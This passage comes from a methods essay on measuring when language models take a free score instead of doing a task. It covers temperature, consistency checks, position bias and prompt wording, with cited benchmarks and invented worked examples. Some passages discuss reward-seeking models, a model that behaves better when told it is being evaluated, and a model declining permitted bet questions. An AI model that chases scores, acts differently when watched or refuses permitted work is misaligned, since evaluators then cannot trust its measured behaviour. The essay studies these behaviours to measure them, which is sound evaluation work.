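where T is the temperature and β is the slope at T = 1. Halving the temperature doubles the slope, and doubling it halves the slope. The invented model takes a 50-point offer 18% of the time at a temperature of 1, 5% of the time at 0.5 and 32% of the time at 2. Its switching point stays at 65 throughout.

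The slope depends on the sampling temperature as well as on how strongly points affect a model's choices. Two models can have different slopes only because the experimenter or the developer chose different temperatures, so any report of a slope should include the temperature.

When answers are longer, temperature may also move the switching point, because it affects the words before the choice as well as the choice itself. At a Pampers price of 31 cents, Sun and Zhang found that temperatures below 1 increased the more popular brand's lead, while temperatures above 1 brought the shares closer together. They also warn that at any temperature other than 1, the probabilities at the pivot may not average to the true shares.

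At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating the same prompt 40 times adds almost no information. Sun and Zhang did see small variations in the probabilities even at this setting. Kumaran and colleagues used models that gave identical logits for identical images, so they introduced variation by changing irrelevant details such as the positions of shapes. A free-score experiment could similarly use 40 different lists of 40 numbers. The slope would then show how much the switching point varies between lists, rather than how random the model's repeated choices are on one list.

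### Choices made after reasoning

Reading the probabilities before a model reasons would save a lot of computation, but the model's answer may change as it reasons. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted the reasoning of Qwen3 models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in 32% of queries, averaged across four kinds of task. It never changed in about half of the multiple-choice questions, and it hardly ever changed when the task was to select a software tool.

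An early reading might therefore be adequate for many prompts, but it is riskier near the switching point, where the model has no strong preference and a short calculation of expected scores could easily change its choice. Before relying on early readings, the experimenter would need to compare them with final choices at several offers.

Reading the probabilities after the reasoning avoids the mismatch, but the experimenter still needs many complete runs because nearly all the randomness is in the reasoning. Once a model has written that it will take the 65 points, the probability of that answer is close to 100%. If it decides in another run to do the task, the probability of taking the points is close to zero. Sun and Zhang prove that using probabilities has no advantage when they are always 0 or 1.

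Many leading models don't support these options anyway. Anthropic tells programmers to leave out the temperature setting for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. The model also rejects requests that supply the beginning of its answer, so the experimenter can't use that method to force an early choice. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off that model's reasoning either. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, lists temperature and token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in documentation from 2025. With these restrictions, the experimenter has to count final choices at the default setting, and the 200 choices in the worked example would require 200 complete responses.

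## Whether the choices are consistent

Curve-fitting software reports a switching point for almost any set of choices, including sets that no single threshold could produce. The switching point is a fair summary only if the choices pass five tests. A second measurement should give about the same answer. The model should never be less likely to take a larger free score than a smaller one. As the free score rises, the model should switch from working to taking it only once. The switching point should respond sensibly to the amount of work, and the model's choices among several tasks should not form a cycle.

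Consistency can't be measured if the model won't choose. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* left Claude Opus 5.5 out of its main analysis because the model declined to answer so often, including every time in a condition where it was playing for its own game tokens and nothing else was at stake. The researchers suspect the wording triggered a safety filter. In a free-score experiment, counting refusals as decisions to work would raise the switching point, so the experimenter should report them separately.

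### Repeatability

Near the switching point, a model's choices may differ between runs, but its acceptance rate should stay about the same from batch to batch. If the invented model has a 50% chance of taking 65 points instead of converting 40 numbers, about 95% of batches of 40 runs should contain between 14 and 26 acceptances. If three batches had 8, 31 and then 12 acceptances, something probably changed between them, such as the model version or the list of numbers, because independent runs would very rarely vary this much.

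The switching point should also be similar when the measurement is repeated. The fit in the worked example had a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. Estimates of 65 and 69 are therefore compatible. If the true switching point had not changed, a gap as large as the one between 65 and 73 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

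*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* measured repeatability with a bet. Four models chose between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a guaranteed amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. They made each of the eleven choices 50 times. The researchers estimated the standard deviation that the switching point would have if each choice were made only once. It was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. A higher figure means more variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable.

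Even Opus 5's figure is only about 3% of the bet's average payoff of 10 tokens. The invented model's equivalent is about 12.5 points, or 16% of the task's expected score, so its choices are much noisier than these models' choices were. These models' choices might be noisier when one of the options involves work.

As with perfectly separated choices, a small spread doesn't show exactly where between two neighbouring offers a model switches.

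### Larger offers and a single switch

To check that larger offers are never less attractive, the experimenter compares the acceptance rates at neighbouring offers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* counts a reversal when acceptance of the certain amount falls by more than 5 percentage points and by more than 2.25 standard errors as that amount rises one step. For rates P₁ and P₂, with n trials at each offer, the standard error of the difference is

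√[P₁(1 − P₁)/n + P₂(1 − P₂)/n].

The researchers also set a minimum for each variance, since two unanimous results would otherwise give an error of zero.

Suppose the invented model takes 33 of 40 offers of 80 points but only 30 of 40 offers of 95. Acceptance falls by 7.5 percentage points, but the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. In the previous section's example, by contrast, the model took 38 of 40 offers of 95 points and only 10 of 40 offers of 100, a fall of about nine standard errors.

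Consistency is simplest to test without a task. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when it had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. The model wrote that $30 was more, but settled on "Indifferent" because, as an AI, it couldn't really receive money or make a choice. It then gave $30 as its final answer anyway. A model that acted on such reasoning about points might ignore the size of a free score even though it understood the offer.

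The same researchers tested whether models switched only once between a certain $20 and a gamble as the gamble improved. The gamble paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, and p rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A model with one threshold should move from the certain amount to the gamble once, so switching back lowered its score. Other tests in the same set checked whether models gave definite answers, avoided cyclic preferences and ignored features common to both options. Models that reasoned before answering did better on the full set than those that did not.

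Counting the switches in one pass through the offers is too strict a test of consistency when choices are noisy. The invented model has a single threshold at 65 points, yet about a quarter of its passes through 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95 points would contain more than one switch. Counting how often the acceptance rate crosses 50% is a better test. With the dip at 100, the rate rises above 50% at about 65 points, falls below it between 95 and 100, and rises above it again if the model accepts 120, so no single number can summarise the three crossings. A fall from 95% to 75% would also be a reversal, but it would leave only one crossing, so the switching point might still be usable.

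### Price lists in separate decisions

Economists sometimes show a person a whole price list and ask where they would switch. This guarantees a single switch, even if the person would have chosen differently one row at a time. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* instead presented each row as a separate decision and gave the model no sign that other rows existed, so the model could not use the range of offers as a guide and its choices could be inconsistent. Each decision appeared equally often with the certain option first and second.

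In the bet for 20 tokens, showing the eleven amounts together instead of separately moved Opus 5's switching point by about 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the bet's average payoff. The format made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

The researchers also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 5. Each model faced 21 sets of choices. Eight used game tokens, and the rest described situations such as choosing a crop during a drought or a computing routine for an AI system. A model failed a set if its choices contained a reversal, if its switching point lay at the edge of the tested range, or if it chose a plainly worse option at either end. The older models failed 16 of their 147 sets, and the newer models failed 6.

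These results suggest that most current models would pass the basic tests when both options are just amounts or outcomes. The researchers excluded the failed sets before comparing the models' attitudes to risk. A free-score experiment should also report how many sets failed at each task length, because dropping them silently would make the model look more consistent than it was.

Most of the frontier models switched abruptly, within one step of the list, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several sets. If a model switches abruptly, it needs few repetitions, and even one stray choice far from its threshold is worth checking, but a model that switches gradually will make many such choices without being inconsistent.

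A consistent list of choices at one scale may not predict the choices at another. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a bet averaged $10, but when the average was $10 million, it accepted about 8% less than that in place of the bet. This is another reason to repeat the search at several task scores.

### The response to more work

In the invented example, the switching point falls from 90 to 65 to 20 points as the list grows from 10 to 40 to 160 numbers. Suppose the results had been 90, 40 and 60. The switching point would then be higher for 160 conversions than for 40, even though the model fails more often on the longer list. The difference of 20 points is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be noise. None of the three simple choosers in the first section behaves this way. A model that values each conversion for its own sake might, and the experimenter could test this by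 checking whether the model also picks the longer list when neither list earns points.

Tak and colleagues ran a similar test with waiting instead of work. Models chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as $11 today or $25 in seven days. The researchers fitted the surface

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where d is the extra delay and r is the premium, meaning how much larger the later sum is as a share of the sooner one. Setting the probability to one half gives the indifference contour, r = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. If waiting makes the later sum less attractive and a higher premium makes it more so, b₁ is negative, b₂ is positive and the contour slopes upwards. A longer wait then requires a higher premium.

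Most of the models tested lacked this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted contour sloped downwards, as if the model needed less compensation for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. Its contour sloped upwards with reasoning on or off, so each measurement looked sensible by itself, but the premium it required differed between the two settings.

These were small open models, and larger ones may do better. The wrong slope also doesn't show that Qwen3-4B likes waiting. In another experiment, several models appeared more willing to accept a gamble when its possible loss was larger, and the researchers took this as a failure to represent the task. If a model's switching point rises with the workload, an experimenter should likewise rule out a misunderstanding before concluding that the model values work.

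### Cycles among tasks

Free scores put different tasks on one scale, which makes cycles easy to look for. The invented model switches at 65 points when the task is to convert 40 numbers, and at 20 points when the task is to convert 160. It should therefore choose 40 conversions over 40 free points, and 40 free points over 160 conversions. If it mostly chose the 160 conversions when offered the two tasks directly, its choices would form a cycle, and the switching points would have failed to predict which task it prefers.

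The experimenter measures consistency by checking the three pairwise choices in every set of three options and calculating the share of sets that form a cycle. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that picks at random produces cycles 25% of the time.

Wang and colleagues calculated cycle rates for their 20 models, which chose between questions to answer and between occupational tasks. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67). These choices were not corrected for position bias, and a model that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as one that picks at random if the options are in random order. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation on questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models (p = 0.02), and the rank correlation was no longer significant (−0.43, p = 0.13). On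 the occupational tasks, which are closer to agent work, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

They prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a model with cyclical choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for describing a model's overall behaviour. The cause matters more in a free-score experiment, because the experimenter can correct for position bias by balancing the order of the options, but this won't remove a cycle that comes from the tasks.

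Cycle rates also depend on how close the options are in value. If the invented model chose between tasks with the same noise as in the worked fit, three tasks worth 90, 65 and 20 points to it would form a cycle about 0.2% of the time. Three tasks worth 65, 63 and 61 points would do so 24% of the time, though the model's values are equally consistent in both cases. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences between questions, so some of the fall in cycles may come from fewer near-ties. Repeating each choice and comparing the majorities would help separate this explanation from more consistent values.

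Their paper also cites *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' revealed and stated preferences and found only moderate internal coherence. It is therefore unclear whether more capable models choose consistently, at least between tasks.

### Noise and systematic violations

Random noise matters most near the switching point, where a small disturbance can change the choice, and it averages out over more runs. A systematic violation persists at the same offer however many runs the experimenter adds. The simplest way to tell the two apart is to note any offers where the choices look inconsistent in a first batch and repeat only those in a second. If the model accepted 100 points in 10 of 40 runs the first time and in 11 of 40 the second, the dip in acceptance at that offer is systematic.

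Some experiments remove the sampling noise. Tak and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable token, so chance variation between identical prompts can't explain the downward-sloping contour. Any variation came from the amounts, the wording or the order of the options.

A systematic pattern can also look like noise. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 picked the later sum 47–53% of the time. The researchers found that the model was following the position of the options rather than guessing.

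The order of the options could also produce a false switching point. Suppose the invented model takes 65 free points in 20 of 40 runs, which would normally mean indifference. If it took them in all 20 runs where the free score came first and in none of the others, its choices depended entirely on the order. A model choosing at random would produce that exact split about once in a trillion experiments. Tak and colleagues found a similar case in Olmo3-7B Instruct, which seemed neutral between known and unknown odds until they noticed that it was mostly following the order of the options.

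### Fixed rules

A model can pass all five tests without weighing the task against the free score. Suppose it always does the task, whatever the free score. Its choices are the same on every repeat. Because it never accepts the free score, its acceptance rate can't fall as the offer rises, and it never switches back. A longer list doesn't move its choices in the wrong direction. It ranks every task above every free score, which creates no cycle as long as it ranks the tasks consistently among themselves.

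| Chooser (invented example) | Taken at 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented model | 2 of 40 | 7 | 20 | 33 | 38 | 65 |
| Always does the task | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Always takes the free score | 40 of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | none |
| Takes any offer above half the task score | 0 of 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | between 50 and 65 |

A model can pass the consistency tests by ignoring the offer, because its choices then never contradict one another. But an indifference point requires the model to choose each option at some offers, so the experimenter must also check that the choices change within the tested range. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Qwen3-8B failed this check on the dollar bets with the widest spread of payoffs, where it took the certain amount at every step of the list, down to the lowest. The researchers did not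 use a switching point for those bets.

Rules can also explain why a model's choices are stable. The same researchers compared situations in which a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, with others in which it was just a lower number. Models avoided risk in both, but changes to the prompt moved the switching point by only 1–6% of the tested range when there was a stated consequence, compared with 15–24% when there wasn't. The researchers tentatively suggest that a stated consequence leaves some models with only one defensible policy, which they apply to every offer.

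A rule may work only in the range the experimenter tested. In the deadline experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that only leading commercial models chose the payment that would arrive by the deadline 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models among them used an all-or-nothing heuristic that stopped working at longer deadlines.

The behavior in the last row of the table is harder to detect because it has a switching point. A chooser that takes anything above half the task score appears to weigh points against work, but it would switch at the same place for 10 numbers as for 160. Calculating the expected score is a better rule, but it can also ignore the work. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, most older models could calculate expected values but more often let the described situation override them. Among the choices that did follow expected value, the share in which the model's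 reasoning never engaged with the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model that treated a free score this way would switch at 80 points for 40 numbers, however tedious the conversions were.

To find out which rule a model uses, the experimenter can change the task score, the chance of success and the workload one at a time. Doubling the task score to 200 moves the threshold for both the half-score rule and the expected-score rule. Reducing the chance of success from 80% to 50% moves only the expected-score threshold. Lengthening the list under proportional credit should move neither threshold, but a model that prefers less work should switch at a lower free score. A model that always does the task will keep doing it even when the task is worth nothing and the free score is 100 points.

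## How order and wording move the switching point

If a model favours whichever option the prompt lists first, its switching point depends on the order of the options, and the experimenter may mistake this bias for an attitude to work or points. Other details, such as the language of the prompt or the length of each description, can also move the switching point.

### Adding position to the choice curve

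The experimenter can measure the lean by adding a position term to the choice curve:

log[P / (1 − P)] = β(f − m) + δx,

where x is 1 when the free score comes first and −1 when the task does, and δ is the strength of the position effect in log-odds. A positive δ favours the first option and a negative δ favours the second. The curve crosses one half at f = m − δx/β.

Suppose the invented model has a slope of 0.1, a true threshold of 65 points and a position effect of 1. Its switching point is 55 when the free score comes first and 75 when the task comes first. The score-maximising threshold is 80, so the gap is 25 points in one order and 5 in the other. An experimenter who used only one order could conclude that the model has a strong tendency to avoid work or only a slight one, depending on the order.

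| Free score (invented example) | Taken when listed first | Taken when listed second | Average of both orders | With no position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 12% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| 50 | 38% | 8% | 23% | 18% |
| 65 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 92% | 62% | 77% | 82% |
| 95 | 98% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

Averaging the two orders recovers the threshold of 65 but flattens the curve. Acceptance rises from 25% to 75% over about 27 points instead of 22, so the model looks less consistent than it is in either order. Fitting the position term recovers both the threshold and the slope. The simple average also requires both orders to appear equally often at every offer. If the free score came first in 60% of trials, the averaged curve would cross 50% at about 63.

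An experimenter could also measure the position effect by making the two options equally good, for example by offering 65 free points in both positions. Buchanan and Foster note that a model with no preference and no bias towards the first option should give each label half of the choice probability. A model with a position effect of 1 would pick the first option about 73% of the time. This check is useful but doesn't replace testing both orders, because the effect may change when the options differ.

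### Models that always pick the first option

A model that always picks the first option takes the free score whenever it is listed first and never when it is listed second. Averaged over both orders, the model takes the free score 50% of the time at every offer from 0 to 120 points, which looks like indifference unless the experimenter plots the two orders separately.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) screened for position bias before estimating any preferences. The benchmark has 28 models choose between hotels in New York, in 3,600 tasks that each appear in two orders. Five small open models picked the first-listed hotel so often that Kireyev classed them as position-locked. The rates were 100% for Llama 3.2 1B, 99.5% for Mistral 7B, 98.5% for Qwen3 0.6B, and 88.2% for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other models leaned less strongly, and not always towards the first hotel. Several Qwen3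 models picked the first hotel only about 20% of the time.

When the temperature was raised from 0 to 0.7, most of the locked models (four) still took the first option at least 89% of the time. Qwen3 0.6B fell to 52.2%, close to an even split, but the hotels' features explained almost none of its choices, so a model can pass a test for position bias by choosing at random.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects more favourably. It suggests that a model with no preference may always answer "A" when forced to choose, so averaging over both orders correctly gives a 50–50 split. In support, it finds that averaging makes a fitted preference model much better at predicting choices left out of the fit. This interpretation is plausible for near-ties, but a model that ignored both options would also produce a 50–50 split. Lopsided offers can distinguish the two explanations, because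 a model that uses position only to break ties should choose by content when the free score is 0 or 120 points, while a position-locked model should still choose by position.

Offering a third answer, such as "no preference", would also help show where a model is indifferent. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how models value lives in different countries, using one rating scale with a neutral midpoint and one without. The scale without a midpoint produced a ranking of countries, but including the midpoint made the scores more uniform. In a free-score experiment, a model that answers "no preference" near 65 points and makes definite choices elsewhere is probably indifferent at that point.

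Order also commonly decides some of a model's choices but not others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. When shown each pair in both orders, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of choices between texts and found that order decided 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

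The position effect can also depend on the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the Qwen model that followed position when given a deadline kept stable preferences across orders when there was no deadline. An experimenter should therefore measure the position effect at every list length, since a model that weighs the options when the list has 10 numbers might choose by position when it has 160.

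If option A always comes first, the experimenter can't tell a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) controls for both preferences by showing each pair equally often in each order and labelling the options with random letters.

### Order and description length in hotel choices

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms, then repeated them with the order of the rooms swapped. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and several extras. They used the choices to estimate how many Hong Kong dollars each model would pay for each feature. They left out several smaller models, partly because these often picked the first room whatever it offered.

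Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both favoured the first room. Gemini's position effect was larger in log-odds (2.4 and 2.9 in the two runs, compared with 2.0 and 1.9 for Llama), but Gemini also responded much more strongly to price. Dividing the position effect by the price effect, like δ/β above, gives the discount the second room needed to make up for its position. The discount was roughly HK$660 to HK$960 for Llama and HK$100 to HK$150 for Gemini, for rooms that cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. A free-score experiment should likewise report the position effect in points, because the same effect in log-odds moves the switching point further when the slope is shallow.

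Swapping the rooms also changed the value of some features. The value of a harbour view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama, rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o, and barely changed for Gemini, from HK$264 to HK$241. A constant lean towards one position can't explain these changes, because the fitted curves already included a term for it. Some of the changes may be noise, since GPT-4o's first figure was not significantly different from zero.

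Rewording the prompt in three ways had little effect on Gemini, more on GPT-4o and most on Llama, where some values became negative. Quoting prices in US dollars gave broadly similar results, with a few exceptions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 also gave broadly similar results, though Llama's values again varied the most between runs.

The length of a description mattered more. The original prompt explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails, and removing this roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. A longer description of the harbour view, which mentioned famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. The longer text also described a better view, so length can't be the whole explanation.

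The length of each option's description could affect the choice, and a task usually takes much longer to describe than an offer of 65 points. The experimenter could put the task instructions before the choice and then describe each option in one short sentence. Another version could add neutral detail to the free score, such as when the points will appear, to test whether the switching point moves.

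### Response formats and rankings

Kireyev tested how prompt format affects the price models would pay for one extra point in a hotel's review score, out of ten. Six models saw the hotels as JSON records, with the price listed first, or with an added instruction to book for a value-conscious client. Five of them also chose after writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Original prompt | Data records | Price listed first | Value-conscious client | Reasoning first |
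|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | no estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

The dollar values changed a lot, but the order of the models changed much less. GPT-5.4 Nano's values range from $281 to $748 and GPT-5.4 Mini's from $173 to $427. The ranges overlap, but Nano's value is higher in every column. Changing the format tends to move both models' values in the same direction, so comparing them under the same format removes much of that variation. The order of Qwen3 4B and Gemma2 9B is less consistent, since Qwen's value is higher in four columns but Gemma's is higher when the client is value-conscious.

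Similarly, an experimenter might show that one model switches at a lower free score than another, even if they can't give a single switching point for either model. They would have to test both models with the same formats.

### Rewording and language

Cedro and colleagues reworded the offer of money for a 60-minute wait in ten ways. When the user asked for help in the first person, GPT-4o's switching point fell from €5.32 to €2.49. The bootstrap standard deviations were €0.30 and €0.20, so the fall is nearly eight times the standard error of the difference.

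Small additions could also matter. Mixtral's price rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when the appointment was with a family doctor and fell to €2.10 when it was with a lawyer. These changes might be reasonable, since some appointments shouldn't wait. At a temperature of 0, Gemini 2.0 Flash switched from accepting one offer to rejecting it when the researchers changed a single space in the prompt, which is harder to explain.

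Llama 3.3 70B seemed to be the most robust model in English, but its price varied widely across languages. The price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version, including those that changed the appointment or mentioned the user's gender. It rose to €1.72 in Dutch and €6.14 in French, and in Chinese the model refused every amount up to €1,000. Testing only English paraphrases would have missed this variation.

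Newer models may be more robust, but stability under one kind of change clearly doesn't guarantee stability under another.

### A price curve that depends on the briefing

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in a game about harvesting corn by tractor. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve around it, which usually uses 2 units. The standard briefing says that the model's score depends on crops, teamwork and moral conduct, but doesn't mention animals. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, and each model plays 30 shifts.

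The researchers varied the penalty for swerving and measured how often each model hit animals. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of the animals at the lowest penalty and 38.7% when the penalty was 8 units. The rate rose by only about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Terra and did not visibly change for GPT-5 mini. Across all the penalties tested, the penalty's effect was statistically clear for four of the six models.

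Sonnet 5's curve never reached one half, so it has no switching point in the tested range. The researchers could not raise the penalty for avoiding obstacles further, because they used rocks to check that models understood the penalties. A model lost 10 units for hitting a rock, so if avoiding one had lost it more than that, a model that understood the game would have hit the rocks too. Experimenters who offer a free score should likewise make sure that any check on understanding still works at the highest offer.

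The results were fairly repeatable. Three runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same day gave rates of 38.7%, 40.3% and 45.1%. Six weeks later, Gemini's rate on the same prompt was 39.4%, and Sonnet 5's was 19.0%, up from 17.8%.

But the rates depended heavily on four bullet points in the briefing that described the controls and never mentioned animals. They were left over from an earlier version of the game. Without them, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 17.8% to about 3%, and Gemini's from 38.7% to about 4%. Adding back any one bullet had little effect, as did adding neutral text of the same length. The researchers think the full set led models to reason like drivers following a machine's rules, but their tests don't establish the cause.

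Removing the bullets also left the researchers unable to distinguish three of the models. With the bullets, GPT-5 mini drove over 5.4% of the animals, clearly fewer than Sonnet 5 or Gemini. Without them, all three drove over about 3–5%. The largest differences remained, since GPT-4o mini drove over at least 98% of the animals with either briefing. Repeating the original prompt would not have shown which differences depended on the bullets.

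### Framings of a free score

Some changes to a free-score prompt may affect the model's choice even though they leave the possible scores the same. No published study seems to have compared these changes, so we can only guess at their effects.

| What varies | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the choice | Skip the task and receive 65 points | Accept 65 points |
| Permission | No comment on which choice is acceptable | Either choice is acceptable |
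| Source of the score | The user awards the points | An automatic grader awards the points |
| Gain or loss | Start with 0 points and gain 65 | Start with 100 points and lose 35 |

The word "skip" draws attention to the work left undone, so a model trained to be helpful may avoid that option. "Accept" sounds like agreeing to a request. A model may also tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, so the experimenter can ask half the time whether it will take the points and half the time whether it will do the task.

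A model may assume that it is supposed to work unless the prompt says it may take the points, and it may read that permission as a hint that it is expected to take them. The harvest game suggests that a model can use a stated rule to justify its choice. Gemini cited the rule that driving over things was free in 54% of its reasoning about animals with the full briefing, compared with 32% with the shortened one.

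The source of the score may matter most for a model that seeks reward. In the o3 experiment, a hint about reward lost its effect when the researchers renamed the field that contained it. The stated basis of scoring can also have a large effect. In the harvest game, telling Sonnet 5 that it was in an evaluation reduced the share of animals it drove over from 19.0% to 10.1%, and telling it that the treatment of animals counted towards its score reduced the share to 0.6%. If the switching point changed when the points came from a grader instead of a user, that change would be informative, and averaging over the two versions would hide it.

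In the loss version, the model starts with 100 points and loses 35 if it takes the free option, all 100 if it fails the task and none if it succeeds. The final scores are still 65, 0 and 100, so a score-maximiser's threshold doesn't change. People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. If the invented model did the same, the 6 points it gives up to avoid risk could disappear, and its switching point would rise from 65 to 71 without any change in its attitude to work.

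### A stability test

The experimenter should first decide which changes should leave the choice the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that different wordings measure the same thing and keep the task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method constant. By this standard, "take 65 points" and "receive 65 points" are paraphrases, but a version that changes who awards the points may not be one. The experimenter can average over paraphrases, but should report results separately for changes that may alter the meaning of the offer, such as adding a one-sentence promise of partial credit.

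The experimenter then crosses the paraphrases with both orders and at least two response formats, such as a single letter and a structured record. With five wordings, two orders, two formats, five offers and ten runs of each combination, the test needs 1,000 choices per list length. Each wording gets 200 choices, as in the earlier worked fit, so its switching point again has a standard error of about 2 points. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a similar approach for models that grade text, fitting a separate slope and set of thresholds for each wording.

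The table gives invented results for the usual model at two list lengths and for a second model at one.

| Wording (invented example) | First model, 40 numbers | First model, 160 numbers | Second model, 40 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 20 | 72 |
| 2 | 57 | 14 | 73 |
| 3 | 72 | 24 | 68 |
| 4 | 61 | 19 | 75 |
| 5 | 70 | 23 | 67 |
| Average | 65 | 20 | 71 |

For 40 numbers, the first model's five switching points have a variance of 38.5. Random variation between runs accounts for about 4 of this, the square of the 2-point standard error. The remaining 34.5, or about 90%, comes from the wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance similarly for tests with right and wrong answers, but adds a third part for differences between questions. The equivalent here would be differences between lists of numbers, so the experimenter should use the same lists with every wording.

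Lengthening the list from 40 to 160 numbers lowers the switching point by 42 to 48 points under every wording. Changing the wording moves the switching points for both lengths in the same direction, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference between them.

The evidence for a difference between the models is much weaker. If only the first wording were used, the second model's switching point would be 7 points higher than the first model's. That gap is 2.5 times the standard error from random variation and would normally count as significant. But across the five wordings, the difference ranges from −4 to 16 points, with an average of 6.

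*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect between two systems:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 √(2σ²),

where σ² is the error variance of each system's average, leaving out anything that affects both systems equally. For the two invented models, the variance of the differences is 86.5, and dividing by five wordings gives 17.3 for 2σ². The smallest detectable difference is therefore about 8 points. Allowing for the small number of wordings raises it to between 11 and 12. The observed difference of 6 points is too small to interpret either way.

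Ten times as many runs with the same five wordings would reduce the 8.2 points given by the formula only to 7.8, whereas spreading the original 1,000 choices per model over ten wordings would reduce it to 6.0. However, the calculation covers only the kinds of wording the experimenter tried. Llama's switching points in Chinese and the bullet points in the harvest game are good reasons to add a second language and a different set of surrounding instructions, and to report those results separately.

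The variation between wordings also makes the gap between the switching point and the score-maximising threshold uncertain. With five wordings, the average switching point of 65 and the threshold of 80 are each uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. The 15-point gap is therefore uncertain by about 11 points and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26.

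## What a switching point shows about a drive for scores

Suppose the invented model passes every check so far. For 40 numbers it switches at about 65 points, in repeated batches and on average across orders and wordings. The size of the free score affects its choices, or the curve would be flat. But the curve doesn't show why, and a drive for scores is only one possible reason.

### Four explanations for one curve

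A reward-seeking model treats the points as a sign of how it will be graded and picks the option it expects to score well. A model that dislikes work would rather skip the conversions, but requires 65 points to make up for losing the chance of 100. An obedient model tries to do what the user seems to want, so it may read a generous offer as permission to skip the task and a small one as a hint to do it. A model that is only doing arithmetic treats the prompt as a word problem. It compares the numbers, perhaps allowing for risk, because the question seems to call for it, and would do the same if the points meant nothing.

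An experimenter can try to separate these explanations by changing the prompt. They can tell the model that the points are worthless and that nobody will record them, tell it that the user really needs the converted list, or multiply both the task score and the free score by ten.

| Explanation (invented example, 40 numbers) | Points are worthless | User says the task matters | Both scores multiplied by ten |
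|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Ignores the size of the free score | Stays near 65, unless it expects the grader to side with the user | Switches near 650 |
| Dislike of work | Takes the free option even at 0 | Stays near 65 | Switches between 650 and about 730 |
| Obedience | Ignores the size of the free score and follows other hints | Works at nearly every offer | Switches near 650 |
| Arithmetic | Stays near 65 | Stays near 65 | Switches near 650 |

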